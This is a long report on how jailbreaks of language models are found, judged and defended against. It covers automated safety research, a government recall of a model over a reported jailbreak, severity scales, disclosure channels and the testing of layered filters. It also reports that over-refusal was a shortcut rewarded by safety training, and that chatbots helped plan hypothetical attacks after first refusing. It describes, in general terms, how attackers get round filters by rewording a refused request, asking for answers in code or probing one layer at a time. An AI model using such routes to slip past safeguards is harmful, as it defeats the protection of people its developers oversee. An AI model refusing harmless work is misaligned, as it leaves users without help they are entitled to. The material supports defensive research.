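GPT-Red produces attacks to train on, but people still decide how to train the model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make those decisions. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, were given ten kinds of failure to reduce, one at a time, including deception, prompt injection and compliance with jailbreaks.

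Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a training method before it knew whether the method worked. A monitor checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not use data from a stronger model, which prevented them from teaching the small model to copy Claude.

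The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model resisted 40% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, it would have closed two thirds of the gap to full resistance. The overall score is the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so it is zero if there is any benchmark that a method fails to improve.

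For jailbreaks, the agents worked on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The benchmarks included attacks that added strings to a request, used role-play, or had PAIR reword the request. The agents proposed 152 methods, and the best closed 67% of the gap. The methods typically combined training on safe answers with a direct change to the part of the model's activations linked to refusal. The best method also improved the model's score on StrongREJECT, which the agents never saw, and the gain carried over to a model with 7 billion parameters.

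For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Jailbreaks took the longest, at 14.5 hours. The best of the seven human ideas for jailbreaks closed 10% of the gap. The five agents cost about $4 an hour each, or roughly $290 in total by the time they beat that idea, not counting the computation for training. One human idea cost up to $1,200.

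The comparison favoured the agents. The people submitted a written proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores, which tends to inflate it. Anthropic treats the result mainly as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference on jailbreaks. Across seven runs of each kind, the teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error.

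The agents' methods had drawbacks that the headline results don't show. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could not detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. For jailbreaks and four other failures, the best method lowered the model's instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points.

The researchers also tested directly whether resistance carries over to new attacks. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When they tried each team's winning method on the tests that team had not seen, the average change was close to zero. A developer that looked only at the benchmark it had trained for would have concluded that the model was much safer.

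Training for one benchmark also rewarded refusing everything. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. One method that failed left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. Training for several benchmarks at once and testing on another makes such shortcuts easier to spot, though all of these benchmarks use known attacks. The researchers also ran automated audits in which another model invented new scenarios of up to five turns, and the trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure.

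It is less clear how well this would work on the largest models. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, but the results include no separate figure for jailbreaks. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on a different problem, agents also beat human researchers, but The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production.

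### Whether to publish attack tools

OpenAI published an account of how it trained GPT-Red but did not release the model. The company says this is because it deliberately trained malicious abilities into GPT-Red and wants to keep them away from attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes that the company calls the model too dangerous to let anyone else near. OpenAI can still use GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen the models it sells without giving customers the model that produces them.

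Other researchers have published their attacks. *Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents could design stronger attack algorithms than existing ones, mostly by recombining known methods. The researchers released the code and all the attacks, and argue that developers should have to test any new defence against automated attacks of this kind, not just a fixed list of old ones. Anthropic also released 38,961 attacks by human red-teamers with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), hoping to help the field develop shared standards.

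Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Only OpenAI can run GPT-Red, so nobody else can repeat its tests of GPT-5.6 or find out how other companies' models would do against it. Smaller developers, which can't afford to train such an attacker, go without a tool that could make their models safer.

The main argument against publishing an automated attacker is that a release can't be undone, and anyone with a working attacker can run it again after every fix. This argument also applies to AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers, whose code AISI withheld.

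Whether to withhold an automated attacker depends largely on how much it would add to what attackers can already do. Off-the-shelf reasoning models can already jailbreak some other models, and people can build their own versions of *Claudini* with publicly available agents, so keeping its code private would have delayed attackers less than keeping GPT-Red private. The case for withholding GPT-Red is stronger because it took a very large amount of computation to train and kept finding attacks on hard tasks where an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools stalled. Even so, letting vetted outside testers use it on OpenAI's own servers would meet part of the need for independent checks.

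Similar automated research methods can be used for defence or attack. Anthropic released the software that runs its automated researchers so that others could use it to make their models safer. *Claudini* used much the same loop, in which agents propose a method, test it and build on the results, but scored the agents on how well their attacks worked.

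## The recall of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and restored it on 1 July. The technique was a plain-language request to fix faulty code, and the people involved disagreed about whether it was dangerous, or even a jailbreak.

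### From release to recall and back

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, and Anthropic released them on the same day. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software before attackers can use them.

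Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way round the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, but added that the cyber abilities of every company's leading models were a concern.

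On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm Eastern time, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all of them. Willison (2026), whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

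Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

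### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

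Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes some of the output differently, reporting that in one case the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Both descriptions may be accurate, because testers often check a patch by trying the attack on the repaired program and confirming that it fails. A good test can therefore contain much of what an attacker would need.

No search program produced this request, and nothing in it resembles a GCG string. It also lacks the fictional setting or invented role that is usual in a semantic attack. A filter for strange text or attempts at persuasion would not have flagged it.

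Moussouris argues that the reported jailbreak was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. The safeguards did fail in one sense, since the model refused one request and then gave much the same help in response to another, but that does not settle whether they should have blocked the help.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said that the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Later tests supported this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

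This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker very little help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Moussouris, who told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, came to a similar view.

The tests are less informative about what else the technique could do. Someone could make the same request about code with flaws that only the strongest models can find. The tests involved easy flaws, so they can't show whether Fable 5 would have found the harder ones.

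### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so most accounts of the government's reasoning come from unnamed officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's position that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's and would justify a much stronger response. The officials did not publish evidence for it.

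We Got This Covered, citing Politico, quotes a senior White House official as saying that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. Verification would confirm that the technique worked, which Anthropic accepts, but wouldn't by itself show that it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from another model.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source told Fox Business that the company dismissed the government's first concerns, although several sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic replied that in the first call the government gave no details and only asked the company to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. As Willison notes, Axios quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking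 as saying that an "attitude fix" might be enough to end the dispute.

The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted.

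Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, doubted that national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. S&P Global reported that at a later House hearing, Kessler, a Commerce Department official, would neither confirm nor deny press reports about Jassy's part in the decision.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Bullock also thought the order might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

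Anthropic's broader objection was that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product, because every company's models have such weaknesses. The record supports this, since AISI had by then broken every frontier model it had tested. No developer could meet a standard that allowed no jailbreaks. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

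### Why intent is hard to judge

Security work is often dual-use, meaning that the same skills and tools serve attackers and defenders. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block for now |
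| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

A request to fix a program can belong in any of the last three categories, depending on what is wrong with the program. The same request is benign if the flaw is simple but counts as high-risk if only Fable 5 could find the flaw. A classifier that reads the request before the model answers would have to estimate how hard the flaw is to find without having found it. It would also need to know what other companies' models can do, which changes with every release.

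Anthropic says that whether work in the high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Neither is visible in the code, and a user who claims to have permission may be lying. Yong and Bach found that some reasoning models excuse a request without any such claim, by assuming that the user must be a security professional.

Checking users' identity would address the problem more directly than reading their requests more closely. Anthropic says it will block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Mythos 5 already works roughly this way, since only approved organisations can use it. In a second article, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify.

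### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by deliberately blocking some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one that looks slightly safer than it is should still be blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

An example with invented numbers shows why a larger margin is expensive. Suppose users send a million coding requests, of which 100 are harmful:

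| Classifier setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 90 of 100 | about 5,000 (0.5%) |
| Large margin | 99 of 100 | about 30,000 (3%) |

The larger margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if one harmful answer might help someone shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

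The safety margin also changes what a jailbreak achieves. Besides narrow and universal jailbreaks, Anthropic describes minor ones. In these, the user gets past the classifier but only obtains help that falls within the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it, and is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

Anthropic said at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI's tests in July, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, did not find one either. However, experts had got past the safeguards in other ways. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 describes a jailbreak by AISI. AISI developed it in hours for single exchanges and took days to extend it to longer tasks in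 which the model acts as an agent.

Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. To do this, it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, a condition it admits hurts its standing with them.

### The retrained classifier and its cost

Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. It also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

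The 99% figure applies to one known technique and does not estimate how often the classifier would stop a reworded version or a different request with the same purpose.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so the trade-off is hard to judge from outside. Moussouris warned in June that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. In July she wrote that this had happened, because defenders code and debug every day. She also expects other US developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards because they fear export controls on their own models.

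The new classifier sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so defenders still get an answer, though from a weaker model. But Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration, so for that code the classifier passes the work to a model that can do it just as well. The classifier improves security only where Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 would miss, and defenders also lose the most in those cases.

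Moussouris compares the episode with earlier attempts to control dual-use technology. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was broad enough to cover people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and she spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated it. The parallel is strongest for the export order, which took the models away from defenders altogether. A classifier is easier to adjust than an export order, and Anthropic has said it will keep refining this one to reduce false alarms.

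### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Much of the dispute in June came from the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
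| Capability gain (G) | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth (B) | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation (W) | How much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
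| Discoverability (D) | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum G + B + W + D places a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (no real severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If G is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores fits that intention if the risk is roughly the product of the four factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

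log(G′ × B′ × W′ × D′) = log G′ + log B′ + log W′ + log D′

Here G′, B′, W′ and D′ are the underlying quantities, and each axis score stands for the logarithm of one of them, so one more point on any axis multiplies the risk by a similar factor. This reading is only rough, because the scale uses broad descriptions rather than measured quantities.

Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, cannot be fixed soon, or becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

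Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could, so the jailbreak counts as severe. In the third, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

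By the same reasoning, the technique that led to the recall would rate CJS-0 if other models could match everything it unlocked. Its scores for ease and discoverability might have been high, especially after Kahn (2026) and other journalists reported the three-word request, but they would not have counted. If the government was right that the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, the capability gain would have been large and the final score high. The scale would have narrowed the disagreement in June, without settling it, to a question both sides could test, which was how much the technique unlocked that other models could not match.

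Measuring a jailbreak's danger against existing tools makes sense for a decision about one product, because withdrawing a model protects nobody if attackers can switch to another. But when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model count as less severe by this measure, even though attackers can do more than before.

A secret technique scores lower on the discoverability axis than a public one. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate risk, but it means a developer can keep a jailbreak's score down by stopping the person who found it from disclosing it.

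CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft. Three roughly match the draft's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or throughout a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, even though long tasks matter most for serious cyberattacks.

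Other schemes have borrowed from CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. 0DIN, which runs its own bug bounty, uses one to sort hundreds of submissions each month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), this scheme grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

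### Who grades and who hears about it

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft scale but objected to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate a successful attack. Anthropic's rule against lowering a final score only partly addresses this problem, because a developer could still set the four initial scores too low.

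Researchers also have trouble reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to do so. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but these accept only selected researchers, who must sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether researchers who report a jailbreak to one company may warn other companies whose models are vulnerable to it.

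Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

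Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason. A company's record of a danger is evidence that the company knew about it, which could help someone sue for negligence. Researchers also face legal risks, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use, and promises not to take legal action against security researchers often don't cover jailbreaks.

After the recall, Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that avoids many of these problems. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. However, the channel doesn't pay for findings or cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since they see no difference in severity that would explain it.

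They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected companies.
- Developers should publish the criteria for a high-severity jailbreak, with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
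- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to block them.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house. It would accept reports from vetted researchers, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would fund the rewards and get a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took.

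The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. A company can usually repair a software bug completely, but blocking one jailbreak may leave close variants working, so publishing a jailbreak after a fix is riskier than publishing a bug.

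CNAS would give much of the same work to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA take in reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and match the response to the severity. This would put the assessors close to the people who can order a recall, but an independent body would be better placed to challenge those people. The White House launched a clearing house in July, which Moussouris discusses, but it coordinates the repair of ordinary software vulnerabilities.

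Neither proposal would have changed how Anthropic learned of the problem in June, since Amazon told it directly. Either could have provided a neutral test of the reported technique on other models before the government acted. But such a test takes longer than 90 minutes, so it would have helped only if officials had been willing to wait.

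## What several layers of defence achieve together

Every kind of safeguard described so far has failed against some attack, so developers combine several. Together, the layers can stop far more attacks than any one alone, provided they miss different attacks. However, researchers have mostly measured defences one at a time, and most of the layers no longer apply when an attacker has their own copy of the model.

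### What each layer checks

The layers differ mainly in the information they use:

| Layer | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The conversation, as the model understands it | Unfamiliar formats and conflicting instructions |
| Input filter | The request, before the model answers | Disguised requests, and hostile text that arrives later from a tool or a stored memory |
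| Reasoning monitor | The chain of thought | Plans the model doesn't write down |
| Activation monitor | The model's internal activations | Attacks that leave the activations looking normal |
| Output filter | The answer | Answers in code, and actions the model has already taken |
| Access controls | Who the user is | An approved user who is dishonest or whose account someone has stolen |
| Usage review | Patterns over many requests | A finished jailbreak that someone uses only a few times |

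Timm and colleagues recommend most of these layers to developers. They argue that monitoring the reasoning may have a basic advantage over filtering the answer. A useful model has to follow users' instructions about the style of its answers, and an attacker can exploit this by asking for an answer in code. Users don't see the reasoning, so the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow their style instructions there. The content may therefore appear in plain language in the reasoning even when the answer is in code.

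Timm and colleagues recommend that input and output filters be able to read common codes, structured data and text inside images, and that they take the whole conversation into account. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots gave a government watchdog information for hypothetical attacks after initially refusing. A filter that reads each message separately can't connect a request with an earlier refusal.

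### A detector that reads activations

One activation monitor is the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Another is Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which Zhang and colleagues designed to work without examples of jailbreaks.

A network passes a prompt through a series of processing stages, with a new set of activations at each one. Zhang and colleagues observed that harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout. A jailbreak often starts out close to openly harmful requests and moves towards the harmless ones in later stages, which helps it avoid a refusal. MTK looks for that movement:

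1. The developer collects a fixed set of reference prompts.
2. For each new prompt, MTK compares its activations with those of the reference prompts at every stage and records how highly the nearest harmless ones rank.
3. The ranks form a sequence that describes the prompt's path through the network. An outlier detector, trained only on the paths of harmless prompts, flags paths that look unusual.

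MTK learns what harmless prompts look like, so every jailbreak in the tests was of a kind it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues tried ten attacks on each of four language models and compared MTK with seven other defences. MTK separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts best in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. On Llama 2, it gave a randomly chosen jailbreak a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 94% of the time, averaged over the ten attacks, and this figure varied little between attacks.

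The detector MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods, which cause many false alarms in other detectors. MTK still caught 85% of attacks on Vicuna in a harder test, where the attacker had full access to the model and the detector and designed the attacks to evade detection.

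These are good results for a detector built without jailbreak examples, but the test was easier than real use in some ways. The attacks all started from requests in one public collection, AdvBench, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest as a source of harmful reference prompts. The detector's reference prompts may therefore have included the same kinds of request that the attacks disguised. The test also used Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are old, small models.

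The false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where half of the prompts were jailbreaks. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with these error rates would flag more than 500 harmless requests for every jailbreak it caught. It could still help choose which requests get a more intensive check.

### When the same attack beats every layer

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

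0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same attacks fool all three, the combined system still misses 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. The general rule is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Developers need to measure the second and third terms, because a filter that catches 90% of all attacks may catch very few of those that have already passed the other layers.

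Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. In the next table, each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but some attacks fool every layer, and the remaining failures are independent:

| Attacks that fool every layer | Missed by three layers | Missed by four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If one attack in a hundred gets past every layer, three layers miss about ten times as many attacks as they would if their failures were independent, and adding a fourth layer of the same kind would barely help. Filters built from the same base model or trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same attacks. A layer that uses different information is more likely to catch what the others miss, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they combined a probe of Claude's activations with a classifier that reads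 text.

Attackers choose their inputs, which makes the layers more likely to miss the same attacks. They can discard failed attempts and reuse one that works, so the average miss rate may matter less than whether any practical attack gets past every layer. A later review of usage can still find the attempts that the layers blocked.

Independence between filters' mistakes improves security, but it also makes the system more annoying to use because more harmless requests are blocked. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, the combined system blocks about 3% when their mistakes are independent and 1% when they all block the same requests.

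A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking a request only if two filters both flag it, but then an attacker has to fool only one of them. If each filter independently misses 10% of attacks, this arrangement misses 19%. A first screen that uses little compute, followed by a more careful check, has the same weakness, so the first screen has to miss very few attacks.

### Designing the layers as one system

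*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports that a layered system which stopped every conventional attack on a set of catastrophic-risk requests often failed against STACK, an attack designed for layered defences. The paper uses the "Swiss cheese model" from safety engineering to explain defence in depth, in which each layer is a slice with holes and the aim is that the holes don't line up.

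Their first recommendation is to hide which layer blocked a request. The service should respond in the same format and after the same delay whether the input filter, the model or the output filter blocked it. Otherwise, an attacker can work on one layer at a time, like someone opening a combination lock whose dials click at the right position. Three dials with ten positions each have 1,000 possible settings, but with the clicks, nobody needs more than 30 tries. The drawback is that honest users also learn less about why the service refused them.

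They also recommend keeping the models that act as filters strictly separate from any publicly available model. Otherwise an attacker could practise on the public one without the developer noticing. Finally, developers should test the whole system against attacks designed for several layers, because testing with ordinary jailbreaks can make a layered system look much stronger than it is.

The researchers built the system from open-weight models that were probably much smaller than those in commercial services, and they didn't train its filters on the large sets of generated examples that Anthropic uses. But they let the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could accept. The test covered only English requests about weapons. These details affect the success rates more than the recommendations.

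### Sixteen defences on two small models

Mia and colleagues compared 16 defences in the same simple agent, which had tools, search and memory. Either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, both small open-weight models, wrote the final answers. The researchers tested each defence separately, so the study shows what different layers contribute but not how well they work together.

They used 450 plain requests from the XSTest benchmark to measure refusals, usefulness and delay on both models. The 250 harmless ones often resemble harmful requests, like the question about Harry Potter's criminal history, so they should cause more refusals than ordinary use would. For Llama, they also applied nine jailbreak methods to 50 harmful requests. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and people checked the jailbreak results. Here are some of the figures for Llama:

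| Defence | Average success of nine attacks (%) | Success of the best attack (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usefulness (%) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 76 | 8.0 | 76.0 | 13.6 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1 | 18 | 6.4 | 74.6 | 15.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4 | 20 | 22.0 | 75.3 | 14.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0 | 60 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 59.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1 | 46 | 46.8 | 56.3 | 19.2 |
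| Paraphrase | 0.7 | 2 | 33.2 | 47.0 | 41.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 |

Usefulness is the average of the scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness on the harmless requests. With no defence, Llama gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of XSTest's plain harmful requests, so its 34% average under attack is further evidence that refusing plain requests is a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks.

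SafeProbing, which checks for signs of danger in the model as it generates an answer, did best overall on Llama. It stopped most attacks with little effect on harmless requests. Paraphrasing stopped nearly every attack but made the answers much less useful, perhaps because it often distorted the request. Prompt Guard blocked every request, both attacks and harmless ones. Robust Aligned also refused all 250 harmless requests but still let through 24% of one kind of attack.

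The results varied widely between models. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, made Llama refuse 22.0% of the harmless requests but Qwen only 4.8%. It also raised Qwen's usefulness score from 76.4% to 81.6%. SafeProbing added about two seconds to Llama's response time but nearly doubled Qwen's, from 72 to 141 seconds. With SmoothLLM, Qwen took almost 14 minutes per response.

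Some defences made plain harmful requests succeed more often. PARDEN, which checks the model's output, raised their success rate on Qwen from 3.7% to 44.3%, and Aligner, which rewrites unsafe answers, raised it on Llama from 2.5% to 23.8%. But Aligner cut the average success rate of the nine jailbreaks on Llama to 4.2%, so testing it only on jailbreaks would have missed the increase for plain requests.

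Mia and colleagues combined security, usefulness and efficiency into an overall score, and running without a defence ranked in the top three for both models. This is a poor reason to leave defences out, because the score used only plain requests, most of which the models already handled well. Llama's highest-scoring defence, Self-Eval, still let through 17.8% of the jailbreaks.

The attack-by-attack figures also show how failures can overlap. SmoothLLM and ICD, which adds examples of good refusals to the prompt, each missed about 20% of attacks on average, and both did worst against the same two methods, AutoDAN and CodeChameleon. Because of this shared weakness, about 8% of attacks would get past both defences even if they failed independently within each method, compared with about 4% if their failures were entirely unrelated. If they failed on the same requests as often as possible, the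 figure would be 17%.

The weaknesses of Intention Analysis and JBShield, which uses the model's internal representations, overlapped less. By the same calculation, at most 1.1% of attacks would get past both. But JBShield alone refused 87.6% of the harmless requests, so this pair would be useless in practice. These calculations assume that adding one defence doesn't change how the other behaves, which nobody has tested for these pairs.

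### Safe answers and unsafe actions

An agent can do harm before it gives a final answer, for example by running code or sending an email. Mia and colleagues therefore also judged the plans, memory and tool use of the Llama agent on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks:

| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe plans | Unsafe memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | Not applicable |
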